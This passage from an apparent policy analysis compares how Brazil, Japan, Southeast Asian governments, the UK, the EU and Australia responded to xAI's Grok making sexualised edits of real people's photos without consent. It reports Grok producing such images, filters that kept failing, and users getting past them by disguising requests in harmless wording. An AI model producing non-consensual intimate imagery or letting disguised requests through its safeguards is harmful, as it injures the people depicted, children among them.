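X had until 27 January to confirm that it had done the first and to give a timetable for the others. The authorities cited several laws they could use if X refused. The data protection law allows daily fines and one-off fines of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation. The 2014 internet law allows fines of up to 10% and the suspension of a company's activities. Idec compared the recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire" and wanted an immediate suspension.

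X's local subsidiary, X Brasil, replied that it, X Corp. and xAI were separate companies, and that it had no technical or legal means to intervene in the platform. It also argued that the Grok account was an account like any other. If so, X would be liable for Grok's pictures only under the rules for users' posts. Brazil's internet law generally held platforms liable for those posts only if they defied a court order. The Supreme Court found that rule partly unconstitutional in 2025, but X pointed out that the decision was still open to appeal.

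The authorities argued persuasively that a user and Grok make the picture together, so the provider is a co-author and the immunity does not cover it. Dias adds that Brazilian law already makes platforms liable for intimate images that they fail to remove after a complaint, whatever happens to the appeal. Brazilian courts have also long rejected the separate-companies defence. The 2026 letter had more force than its wording suggested because in 2024, when X refused to suspend accounts linked to an attempted coup, the Supreme Court suspended X across the country and took money for its fines from the accounts of Starlink, another Musk company.

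In the letter of 27 January, X Brasil claimed that X had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts, and that since 20 January a worldwide block had stopped all users from generating non-consensual images of real people. It admitted that the block was hard to build, because some users disguised their requests in harmless words and the system struggled to tell degrees of clothing apart. Brazil's recommendation is unlikely to have prompted the block, although both date from 20 January. Officials signed the technical note behind the recommendation that afternoon, which left hours at most for a worldwide engineering change. Earlier letters from the justice ministry may have helped prompt it.

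The block did not work as X Brasil described it. Reuters' retest found Grok still making sexualised edits a week later, and the Brazilian authorities' preliminary tests also found continuing failures. On 11 February the three authorities declared X's measures insufficient. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026), ANPD and Senacon ordered X to implement safeguards in all versions of Grok immediately and to prove within five business days that they worked, while the prosecutors required monthly reports on the number of removals and suspensions. Dias reports that the authorities threatened daily fines, but gives no amount.

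Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case ends with that order, and no fine is publicly known. The data protection agency (ANPD) has since taken stronger measures against another company. It suspended live streams on the chat platform Discord, and in August it was preparing to check other platforms and AI tools, according to Panho's *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (2026). ANPD also began monitoring whether AI providers and app stores were ready for new duties under a 2026 decree. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported that in late November the agency, the justice ministry and the federal police were still pressing platforms over safeguards against AI-made images of child abuse.

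### Japan's request of 9 January

Japan's Cabinet Office, which oversees the country's AI law, asked X on 9 January to improve Grok's safeguards and curb sexualised images. When the government made the request public a week later, X had not replied, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The minister, Kimi Onoda, said Japan would examine every option, including legal measures, if nothing improved.

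The AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no penalties. Hogan Lovells' *Post-election Japan AI policy regulatory/operational updates* explains that Japan puts the use of AI and investment in it ahead of heavy regulation. The next step available under the act was official guidance, which Bernama reports the government was prepared to issue, but a company that ignored a request could ignore guidance too. Japan has other laws, such as those on obscenity and defamation, but Onoda did not name any that she would use.

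Japan received no answer to its letter, but the limits on the Grok account that X had announced on 14 January, two days before Onoda spoke, applied in every country. Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026) reports that officials knew of the new restrictions but thought they had not fully contained the risk. India had received an answer before X made any such worldwide change.

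### How the three notices compare

| | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat behind the notice | Loss of legal immunity, prosecution | Fines, court action | Guidance without penalties, unnamed legal measures |
| X's reply | After 5 days, on an extended deadline | After 7 days, on the deadline | None after a week |
| Posts and accounts X acted on | About 3,500 posts and over 600 accounts, according to officials | 5,300 posts and 730 accounts, according to X | None reported |
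| Evidence of a change in Grok | The first fix came a day after the deadline | Tests found failures after the claimed worldwide block | Only the worldwide announcement of 14 January |

X replied to India and Brazil, which could penalize it, but not to Japan, which couldn't. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, and X may also have cared more about India's huge number of users or Brazil's readiness to suspend it. Still, the pattern is a reason for an authority to decide on the penalty before sending a notice. X answered both India and Brazil on the last permitted day, so a shorter deadline might have brought a quicker answer, though not necessarily a better one.

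India and Brazil both asked for changes to the product, and X replied to both with numbers of posts and accounts. Those numbers may not be national. The Indian total dates from 11 January and the Brazilian one from 27 January, and they could be the same worldwide tally at two points in time. An authority assessing such a reply should ask which countries a figure covers, how many images Grok made in the same period, and whether its own staff can repeat the company's tests. Brazil came closest to this when it asked for proof that the safeguards worked and ran its own tests. Its February order still counts as a symbolic response by the definitions used here, because nobody has shown that it led to a change in Grok.

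All three authorities also addressed their demands to X, although xAI built and ran the model. This mattered less for India, which had a compliance officer to hold responsible. In Brazil, it gave X Brasil an excuse that the company still used after the order. In August, X Brasil had to file a compliance plan with the country's electoral court, the *Plano de Conformidade* (2026). The plan lists safeguards for Grok, from filters on prompts and images to continuous monitoring, and X Brasil promises in it to coordinate with the developer. But the company also repeats that it has no technical or legal means to intervene in how Grok works. A notice that names the developer as well as the platform would at least make that excuse harder to use.

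## Blocking the service: Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines

A government can block a service without the company's help by ordering the country's internet providers to cut it off. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) wrote to X Corp. and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards and effective moderation. Unlike India, Brazil and Japan, Malaysia addressed Grok's developer as well as the platform. X Corp. replied on 7 and 9 January, mainly describing how users could report bad content, according to Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026). The MCMC objected that this did nothing about the risks in Grok's design, and ordered the block on 11 January, eight days after its first notice. Indonesia had blocked Grok the day before, and the Philippines followed on 16 January.

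### What a block covers

When someone opens grok.com, their device looks up the site's numerical address, usually on a server run by the internet provider, and then connects to that address. Under a blocking order, the provider blocks the lookup, the connection or both. The Grok app relies on the same kind of connection, so a provider can block it too.

The Grok account on X and the chatbot inside X are much harder to block because they reach users through X's encrypted connection. An internet provider can tell that a customer is using X, but not whether she is reading the news or asking Grok to edit a photo, so it would have to block all of X to stop Grok's replies. Only X can switch off the account in a single country.

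Malaysia's communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told reporters that the restriction applied to Grok and not to all of X, Bernama reported. A Malaysian news site tested the block and found that providers had cut off the Grok app and website, but that Grok still answered through X's app and website. TRP's *MCMC Has Temporarily Blocked Musk's Grok AI (But Not Quite)* (2026) attributes this to virtual private networks (VPNs) or to lookup servers outside the provider's control. Part of that explanation came from Grok, which is an unreliable source on the subject. A simpler explanation is that the block never covered X.

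In Indonesia, even Grok's website stayed open at first. *Pemblokiran Sementara Grok dan Alarm "Deepfake" di Indonesia* (Ashri, 2026) describes a test by the newspaper Kompas on the morning of 12 January, two days after the block was announced. Grok still answered questions on its website and on X, but only paying X subscribers could freely use its image features. The minister, Meutya Hafid, had not specified which Grok services the block covered or how long it would last.

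The blocks therefore did not affect the Grok account, which had made nearly all of the public images. A Malaysian with a paid X subscription could still ask Grok for an edit in a public thread, and people abroad could still make pictures of Malaysians. Images already on X stayed there unless X removed them. The "Edit Image" button sends users to grok.com, so the blocks may have disabled it, but nobody is known to have checked.

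### The terms of the three blocks

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 10 January to 1 February | 11 to 23 January | 16 to 21 January |
| Legal basis | A 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, including Section 233 on offensive content | Cybercrime Prevention Act |
| Condition for lifting | X explains itself and shows that it complies with Indonesian law | Effective safeguards, above all for women and children | Safeguards that protect Filipino users |
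| What the companies promised | A letter from X Corp. listing four kinds of measures | X's confirmation that the required measures were in place | xAI's pledge to end image manipulation and exclude pornography |
| Test before lifting | None reported | None reported | Officials said they had checked, but gave no details |

Indonesia's regulation requires operators to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. Because the rule covers systems that "facilitate" such material, the ministry does not have to settle whether Grok or its user made a picture. The ministry kept the block after X's worldwide announcement of 14 January. On 26 January, Meutya told a parliamentary committee that the government was still waiting for confirmation that Grok complied, according to The Star's *Indonesia maintains block on AI chatbot Grok pending compliance* (2026).

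X Corp. then wrote to the minister that it had strengthened technical protections, restricted some features, tightened its rules and their enforcement, and started its incident-response procedure. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that the ministry restored access on condition that it could keep testing these claims and block Grok again. The officials' summary of the four measures is too general to test because it does not specify which features X restricted, in which countries, or for which ways of accessing Grok.

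Malaysia lifted its block after officials met X's representatives on 21 January. The MCMC said it did so because X had confirmed that the required measures were in place on Grok (Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026)). The day before the block ended, Fahmi told parliament that the regulator had received 17 complaints about Grok, and that X's representatives had given assurances that nobody could misuse it to create pornographic or sexual content (The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026)). No safeguard on an image tool is that reliable, and Reuters' reporters were still getting sexualised edits from Grok days after Malaysia restored access. They did not test from Malaysia, but a government could have run the same test there in an afternoon.

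The Philippines was the quickest of the three countries both to block Grok and to move towards restoring it. The telecoms regulator blocked it within 24 hours of the government's request. By 19 January, the Department of Information and Communications Technology had accepted that xAI had resolved the immediate problem, though it did not describe the fixes, according to Technobaboy's *DICT acknowledges xAI's fixes, Grok set for comeback in Philippines* (2026). The department's secretary, Henry Aguda, had told the company that the government would lift the block if xAI protected Filipinos, "and you can use us as reference in other countries", according to When In Manila's *From Ban to Back Online*.

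A senior official at the Philippines' cybercrime centre later said that his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) puts an inter-agency assessment before the block, while Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) puts it after the block but before it was lifted. If the Tribune is right, the assessment examined Grok's faults, not xAI's fixes. Either way, officials did not report how many prompts they had tried or which routes they had covered.

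Indonesia promised continuous testing and the Philippines promised monitoring, but neither is known to have published results since. There is also no public sign that Malaysia retested Grok. A government has less bargaining power once it lifts its block, so it should test before then, from a local connection and on all three routes.

### Did the blocks change Grok?

The blocks made Grok harder to reach, and in Malaysia an outside observer recorded the change and its date. This does not show whether the blocks changed Grok itself.

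The Indonesian and Malaysian blocks came too late to explain the first fix to the account, but they could have influenced the wider measures of 14 January. Indonesia matters to X, which had an estimated 25.2 million users there in early 2025, the third most of any country, according to Ashri. Executives may have worried that the block on Grok would be extended to X. X may also have promised its geoblock with governments like these in mind.

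But X's announcement covered only the routes that the two blocks had left open, not the app and website they were meant to cut off. A company trying mainly to get the blocks lifted would probably have started with the app and website. xAI later said it had extended its filter to them on the day of the announcement. Still, the announcement reads more like a response to critics of the public images, including Ofcom and the European Commission, than to Jakarta and Kuala Lumpur.

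The Star's report on Malaysia lifting its block lists the Philippines among the countries whose backlash preceded X's new measures. The Philippine government announced its block on 15 January, a day after X's statement, so the block cannot have prompted the statement. Anything xAI conceded in the Philippines beyond the worldwide measures could therefore be credited to the block.

The cybercrime centre reported xAI's statement that the platform would no longer allow any content manipulation. Taken literally, this would have left Filipinos unable to edit any photo with Grok. Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026) adds that xAI pledged to disable features that could be used to create deepfakes and to exclude pornographic material. These commitments went further than the worldwide measures, which had only stopped edits that put real people into revealing clothing.

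Two days later the ministry described a much smaller pledge. GizGuide's *DICT lifts ban* (2026) lists stricter limits on prompts about real people and better enforcement of policies, which is close to what X had already announced for everyone. The first official may have overstated the pledge, or xAI may have narrowed it in the talks. Nobody is known to have tested from the Philippines whether Grok behaved differently there, so the extra concession remains an unverified promise.

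The evidence is stronger that the blocks made the companies negotiate. X had answered Malaysia's notices with replies that Fahmi called pro forma, but ten days after the block its representatives met with his ministry. xAI contacted the Philippine government after the block, according to GMA News' *CICC to lift ban on Grok following talks with developer xAI*. Japan, which sent a request but did not block the service, had heard nothing from X after a week. Malaysia's regulator was also threatening to sue, however, so the block may not be the only reason X met with the ministry.

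### Malaysia's lawsuit

On 13 January the MCMC announced legal action against X and xAI for failing to keep Malaysian users safe from Grok. It had appointed solicitors and would start proceedings "shortly", according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission announced commencement of legal action* (2026) recorded the announcement as the start of the action, but there is no public report that the regulator ever filed or formally dropped a case. The threat seems to have lapsed when the block ended.

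On 25 November the same regulator, the MCMC, announced two lawsuits against Google over harmful content on YouTube, seeking 600 million ringgit (about $145 million) in damages. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia's internet regulator sues Google LLC over harmful content* (2026), the MCMC had sent YouTube 74,703 reports in ten months, nearly all about online gambling, and 4,950 of the gambling reports got no response. It based the damages partly on the staff time it had spent. The MCMC had 17 complaints about Grok and the dispute lasted weeks, so it would have had little comparable evidence to take to court. A case about Grok's design would have needed different evidence, such as the regulator's own tests.

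### The objections to blocking

A block meant to stop some users takes Grok's lawful uses away from everyone. The MCMC called its order "preventive and proportionate" in a statement reported by TechNode Global (2026), and all three governments presented their blocks as temporary. The blocks probably inconvenienced lawful users only slightly, since they could still use Grok through X or switch to another chatbot. But people making abusive pictures had the same access through X, so the blocks achieved little.

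The block may have had side effects in Indonesia. After the announcement, many X users complained that direct messages had stopped working, and some had trouble posting comments. Ashri does not establish that the block was the cause, but a provider that blocks addresses shared by several services can easily disrupt services it did not mean to block.

A common objection to national blocks is that users can evade them, and Trajano (2026) adds in *Grok* that unilateral bans may push harmful content into less regulated places. Septiaji Eko Nugroho, who leads an Indonesian group against misinformation, partly agreed. He supported the block but wanted the government to extend it to 19 nudify apps that researchers had identified. Adila Alfa Krisnadhi, who heads an AI degree programme at the University of Indonesia, also supported the block. He thought the government should press for technical limits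 in Grok itself, but doubted that the company wanted them. In January, though, people hardly needed to evade the block to abuse Grok, because its account on X was still open.

Musk called the moves against Grok and X censorship. Meutya answered that sexual deepfakes are themselves a serious violation of human rights and dignity, as Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026) reports. That is a good defence of blocking Grok, but the worry about censorship is about how the power will be used next. Trajano attributes the three countries' speed to their experience of blocking pornography, gambling and illegal sales, and rejects religious conservatism as the main reason, since other conservative societies did not act against Grok. Indonesia's ministry blocked more than 2.7 million pieces of content in 2025, about three quarters of them related to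 gambling.

A ministry with such a system can use it to block a newspaper or a critic as quickly as an image tool. Published reasons, a list of the services affected, an end date and a judge's approval would all make that harder. Malaysia published detailed reasons, while Indonesia set no end date and did not list the services.

### Why the UK and Canada did not impose a ban

In Britain, the debate was about whether to ban X itself. On 8 January the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he wanted "all options to be on the table", including a ban on X, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments take action against Grok AI tool over sexualised images* (2026). On 14 January the campaign group Eko sent a billboard through Westminster urging him to ban both X and Grok, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). The UK never banned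 Grok, although Trajano's commentary refers to its "banning of Grok".

Starmer could not order a ban as the Indonesian minister could, because the Online Safety Act leaves it to Ofcom to ask a court to block a service. Ofcom had only just opened its investigation when X announced its changes, which made an emergency application harder to justify. A ban would also have carried a political risk, because the US congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna had called for sanctions against the UK if it went ahead.

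A British ban on X would have covered the Grok account there, which the three Asian blocks did not. It would also have cut off every British user of X, including people who were using the platform to report that Grok had altered their pictures.

In Canada, members of the public asked the government to boycott X. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, said on 10 January that Canada was not considering a ban. Canada had no law like the Online Safety Act that would let a regulator seek a ban, and the official response came from its Privacy Commissioner.

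## Investigating the platform under online safety law: the UK, the EU and Australia

A ministry can block a chatbot based on press reports, but before fining a platform, a regulator has to hear the company's defence and prove that it broke a legal duty. Ofcom opened a case of this kind against X on 12 January 2026, and the European Commission opened one two weeks later. By early December, neither had published even a provisional finding about Grok.

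In both cases, the regulators are examining whether X looked for the risks that Grok created, took reasonable steps against them and removed illegal images quickly. Neither case depends on any single picture, and Ofcom does not tell platforms which posts to take down. X holds most of the evidence on these points.

### How an investigation runs

When Ofcom (2026) announced its case, it described the procedure that the UK Online Safety Act lays down:

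1. Ofcom gathers evidence. It can send the company legally binding demands for information.
2. If the evidence points to a breach, Ofcom sends the company a provisional decision with its reasons.
3. The company replies.
4. Ofcom considers the reply and makes a final decision.
5. If it finds a breach, Ofcom can order specific steps and impose a fine. The maximum is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is larger.

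If a serious breach continues, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to drop the service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom has said that the law sets a high bar for these orders and that it is unlikely to seek them routinely, because of their effect on freedom of expression.

The European Commission follows a similar order under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its press release on a different case, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), describes the later stages. After preliminary findings, the company can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. A final decision can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

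Gathering evidence takes longest. Both laws rely on risk assessments, in which a company lists the harms its service could cause and what it does about them. British companies must write these assessments but need not submit them unless Ofcom formally asks, according to Ofcom's reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026). The day after the case opened, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026) warned in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace* that the Act's reliance on these assessments, and the secrecy around them, made progress hard to predict. Ofcom sent X its first binding demands within a week, was still sending new ones in February, and was still collecting evidence in October.

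Ofcom can finish simpler cases. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information, and the site introduced the checks. Before the Grok case, Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms. It said its enforcement had led to new age checks on pornography sites and to the adoption of hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abusive images.

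Anyone with a web browser can see whether a site checks ages, but it is much harder to judge whether X took proportionate steps against images that did not exist until a user asked for them. Hash matching doesn't help much, because a newly made image has no stored hash to match.

### Ofcom's case against X

Ofcom moved quickly at first. It contacted X on Monday 5 January, gave it until Friday to explain itself, and opened the investigation the following Monday. xAI also replied that Friday.

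Ofcom's letter and India's notice could each have influenced the first fix to the Grok account, which the companies date to 8 January. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) attributes X's announcement of 14 January to both Ofcom's activity and the public outcry. The evidence doesn't support a much more precise explanation.

Ofcom set out to examine whether the Irish company that provides X in Europe had assessed the risk of illegal content, taken proportionate steps to keep such content away from UK users, and removed it swiftly. The Act treats intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material as priority illegal content, which carries the strictest duties. Ofcom also planned to examine whether X protected children from pornography.

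A platform's duty to update its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service may be easier to enforce than the other duties. The duty to assess illegal content took effect on 16 March 2025, before the Grok account could edit photos and before X added the "Edit Image" button. If X made no new assessment before either change, Ofcom could find a breach without deciding how good Grok's filters should have been. Ofcom has not said what X's assessments contain.

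Ofcom also ran its own tests. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X on 17 February, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controls. The audit was due to run through February and March, while the Delft team was collecting its sample of Grok conversations. The results would be valuable because the Delft team had no official figures to compare with its own 3%, but Ofcom is not known to have published them.

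Ofcom may be unable to publish some of them. It refused a January request for its correspondence with X because the Communications Act 2003 forbids it to disclose information about a particular business that it obtained through its regulatory work, unless the business consents or an exception applies. In the same reply, Ofcom confirmed that it had issued no contravention notices to X or xAI. The rule makes sense for documents that X hands over under legal compulsion, but it is less clear why it should cover what Ofcom's staff see when they ask a public chatbot account for a picture.

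The Act protects people in the UK and does not require a platform to change what users elsewhere can see, even if Ofcom wins outright. X could in principle comply by geoblocking the UK. Someone abroad could then still ask Grok to undress a British woman in a photo, and everyone outside the UK could see the result.

### The fix in October

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside its assessment of X's duties towards children, including the children's risk assessment. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), the official case page, explains that Ofcom did this because X had fixed a problem with its age gate. While reviewing the evidence, Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography that was supposed to be behind the gate. When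 Ofcom raised this with X, the company immediately made changes so that the gate worked consistently.

This fix is the only documented product change to come out of the investigation. Its cause is unusually clear, since Ofcom found the fault and X fixed it when Ofcom complained. But Ofcom wrote that the fault appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had led to the case. The fix did nothing for the people whose photos Grok had altered. Ofcom gave no date for the repair and didn't describe any test afterwards, so the fix falls slightly short of a measured change as defined here.

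The narrower investigation still covers the central allegations, because non-consensual intimate images and sexual images of children are both illegal content. Ofcom made no finding on the duties it set aside and can return to them. It says a smaller case will move faster, which is plausible, although it took nine months to narrow the case. Ofcom promised another update before the end of 2026, and none had appeared by early December.

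Ofcom got more measurable results from X on illegal hate and terror content. In May it accepted commitments from X on this content. Ofcom (2026) published targets for these, including one of 48 hours measured over three-month periods, and X agreed to send performance data every quarter for a year. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reports that the first data, in October, showed faster review of reported posts, though Ofcom still had concerns about how well X took illegal content down.

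Nobody has published an equivalent agreement for Grok. It might have set a maximum rate at which Grok fulfils requests for intimate images of real people, with quarterly tests. The hate and terror commitments concern how fast moderators deal with reports, which X can log easily. A failure rate for an image filter is harder to define, as the disagreements among the January counts showed, but the Delft team defined one using public data and one open-source model.

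### Why Ofcom could not investigate the Grok app

Ofcom's investigation covers X. It does not cover Grok's separate app and website, and the reason is in the structure of the Act, which was drafted around services where users share things with each other and services that search the web. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that a chatbot falls outside the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

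- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers
- it cannot generate pornography

Many chatbots fail one of these tests, and the Act covers them in part. Even then, an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web is generally out of scope unless it is pornographic or the user can share it with other users of the chatbot. Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

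Under the pornography exception, a service that publishes pornography must use effective age checks, and in February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI on that basis. The law might therefore have let Ofcom penalise xAI because a child could see a sexual picture made in the app, but not because the woman in the picture had never consented to it.

The line may also be less clear than Ofcom's explanation suggests. IBTimes UK reported that WIRED went through public links to Grok creations in June, and those links look much like content that users share. Ofcom's February statement addressed the creation of images but not such links.

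The government has since gained the power to close the gap but has not used it. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the Crime and Policing Act became law at the end of April 2026, and ministers can use it to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which takes much less parliamentary time than a new act. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that the Act changed section 216 of the Online Safety Act so that the minister can make regulations to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content.

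On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use it. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) states that the proposals cover image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots. Providers would have to assess how their service might produce illegal content and act to reduce that risk, and would face the same maximum fines as platforms. The department confirmed that Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok in the way it was investigating X. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) adds that ministers propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and are asking how to close the gaps, not whether to.

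The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. By then, the Grok app will have been outside the illegal content duties for well over a year since the scandal began. When the regulations come, Ofcom will have to write guidance and, if it suspects a breach, open a new case.

### The Commission's case

As a precaution, the Commission first ordered X on 8 January to keep internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The order did not require X to change anything. It is about to expire with the case still open, so the Commission will have to extend it unless it already has what it needs.

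On 26 January the European Commission opened formal proceedings. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) names two sets of obligations. X had to assess and reduce the systemic risks of adding Grok's features to its platform, including the spread of illegal content, effects related to gender-based violence, and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. It also had to send the Commission a special risk report before deploying any Grok feature with a critical impact on X's risk profile. At the same time, the Commission widened an investigation of X dating from December 2023 to cover more of the recommender systems that choose which posts users see.

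Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, places the general duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act. These duties apply only to the largest platforms, which include X, so the case covers Grok as part of X but not the separate Grok app.

Opening proceedings also took away national regulators' power to enforce the Act over the same suspected breaches, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains. This stops 27 authorities from reaching different conclusions about one chatbot. It also means that no national regulator can step in under the Act if the Commission is slow, although privacy regulators and prosecutors can still use other laws.

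The special report may become the central issue in the case. If X sent none before it added image editing to the platform, the Commission needs to show only that the feature had a critical impact on risk, and the events of January make that fairly easy to argue. If X replied that nobody could have known this beforehand, its defence would be weak, because 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that users were asking Grok to undress women.

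X can expect the Commission to read its risk assessments critically. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, Sarah K (2026) reviewed the Commission's recent cases for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which produced the estimate of three million images, and found that risk assessments were becoming a central tool of enforcement. The Commission called Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence about how many children used its services. It faulted the shopping platform Temu for relying on general information about e-commerce instead of examining its own service, and fined the company €200 million.

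The Center campaigns for strict enforcement, so its reading of the trend is not neutral, but the decisions it cites are public. Those decisions matter for Grok because Temu was fined for an assessment that was too general, while X's reports, on the evidence so far, contain no assessment of Grok.

### What X's risk reports left out

That evidence comes from the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle, whose *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) summarises a forthcoming study of the reports that X must produce each year under the Act. X has published three, and none mentions Grok or assesses it as a risk.

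The largest platforms had to make their first assessments in the summer of 2023, and xAI did not release Grok until that November. If X's first report dates from then, X can't be faulted for leaving Grok out. Leaving it out of the other two is harder to defend, especially in any report from after March 2025, when the Grok account was already posting pictures in public threads.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok, which she divides into three variants, is either part of X's service or a system related to it. She argues that X should have assessed it in either case, though X might object that Grok belongs to another company. She also worries that if a platform can choose which of its integrated services to report on, it can leave out the riskiest one. She wants the Commission to use the case to settle what counts as a related system.

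Vergnolle also found that X took a narrow view of protecting minors, focusing mostly on age checks and children's access to the platform. Age checks would not help a child who has no X account but whose photo a stranger alters. One report described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a "low risk item". In November 2025, the board that advises the Commission listed such material among the recurring risks on large platforms, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

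Her essay gives the number of child sexual abuse images as "at least" 23,000. The Center's figure was a rough estimate, not a minimum, and it covered sexualised images of likely children, which are not necessarily all illegal. These errors don't affect her findings about the reports.

Vergnolle concludes from the omission that Europe already had rules that, if properly enforced, should have prevented the scandal. She doubts that adding new rules is better than vigorously applying the existing ones. She wrote this the week the EU's ban on AI systems for making such images took effect. Her strongest point is that child abuse material is the content whose illegality is least in doubt. She asks what anyone can expect from the Commission on contested subjects such as disinformation if it can't get results here.

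She is largely right about X. The duty to assess Grok before deployment already existed, and a serious assessment could have drawn on the press reports of May 2025. Her argument is weaker for the separate app, which the Commission's case does not cover, and for the small nudify services that fall below the threshold for the strictest duties. In those cases a new rule adds something that better enforcement of the old one could not. New rules and better enforcement also compete less directly than she implies, because a breach of a ban on a type of system is simpler for a regulator to prove than a failure to manage systemic risk.

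### Australia: codes, standards and a defeat in court

Australia's regulator, eSafety, wrote to X in January to ask what safeguards it had against the misuse of Grok and how it was complying with Australian law. It pointed out that it could order the removal of individual images, and that X and Grok also had duties under industry codes and standards. X's answer is not public, and no formal finding or fine against X or xAI over Grok is known.

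Australia took a different approach from the UK. Under its 2021 Online Safety Act, which is unrelated to the British law of the same name, each part of the online industry drafts a code for its own type of service. If eSafety finds a draft inadequate, it can write a binding standard itself. The codes and standards that applied in January dealt with the most serious material, such as sexual images of children. They mostly did not cover sexualised edits of adult women, and eSafety's main tool against those was an order to remove them.

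In August eSafety lost a case about which of these instruments applied to X. Both sides accepted that X was a social media service and had to follow the industry's code for such services. eSafety argued that X was also a "relevant electronic service", the category that includes messaging, and therefore had to follow eSafety's own standard for that category. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court frees X Corp from second online safety standard* (2026) reports that the court disagreed, holding that the Act puts each service into only one category and that overlapping categories would leave companies with unclear and possibly conflicting obligations.

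eSafety had feared that companies would pick whichever category suited them. The court replied that the Act defines the categories, so a service's classification is an objective question and not the company's choice.

The case affects what eSafety can do about Grok, although it was not about Grok. For the Grok account and the chatbot inside X, eSafety will probably have to use the social media code. The standalone app is probably in a third category, for other websites and apps, and eSafety's standard for that category includes duties for high-risk AI image generators. If so, Australia had rules for the standalone app when the UK had none, although those rules would help mainly with images of children.

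eSafety has since asked for more. In October its commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, was due to give evidence to a federal inquiry on AI, and The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the regulator was calling for better protection from harmful AI content. New powers have come into force too. Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* describes higher penalties for platforms that ignore removal notices, and a power to block services "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nudes.

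That wording is aimed at nudify services and would not normally cover a general-purpose image tool like Grok. The word "used" gives eSafety a little room to argue that it does, because by several counts most of the pictures the Grok account made at the peak in January were sexualised. But the argument would be difficult, since many of those pictures were not fake nudes and Grok also answers millions of ordinary questions.

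### Too slow, or careful enough?

On the day Ofcom opened its case, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, asked it to finish swiftly because the public and the victims "will not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X after reports AI chatbot Grok used to create sexualised*. Eleven months later Ofcom was still gathering evidence, which is not unusual for cases under these laws.

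| Case | Opened | Latest public step | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: X, transparency duties | December 2023 | Fine in December 2025, plan to comply accepted in July 2026 | 2 years to the fine |
| EU: Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings in December 2026 | Over 2½ years, no final decision |
| UK: X and Grok | 12 January 2026 | Narrowed in October 2026 | 11 months, no provisional decision |
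| EU: X and Grok | 26 January 2026 | Proceedings open | 10 months, no preliminary findings |

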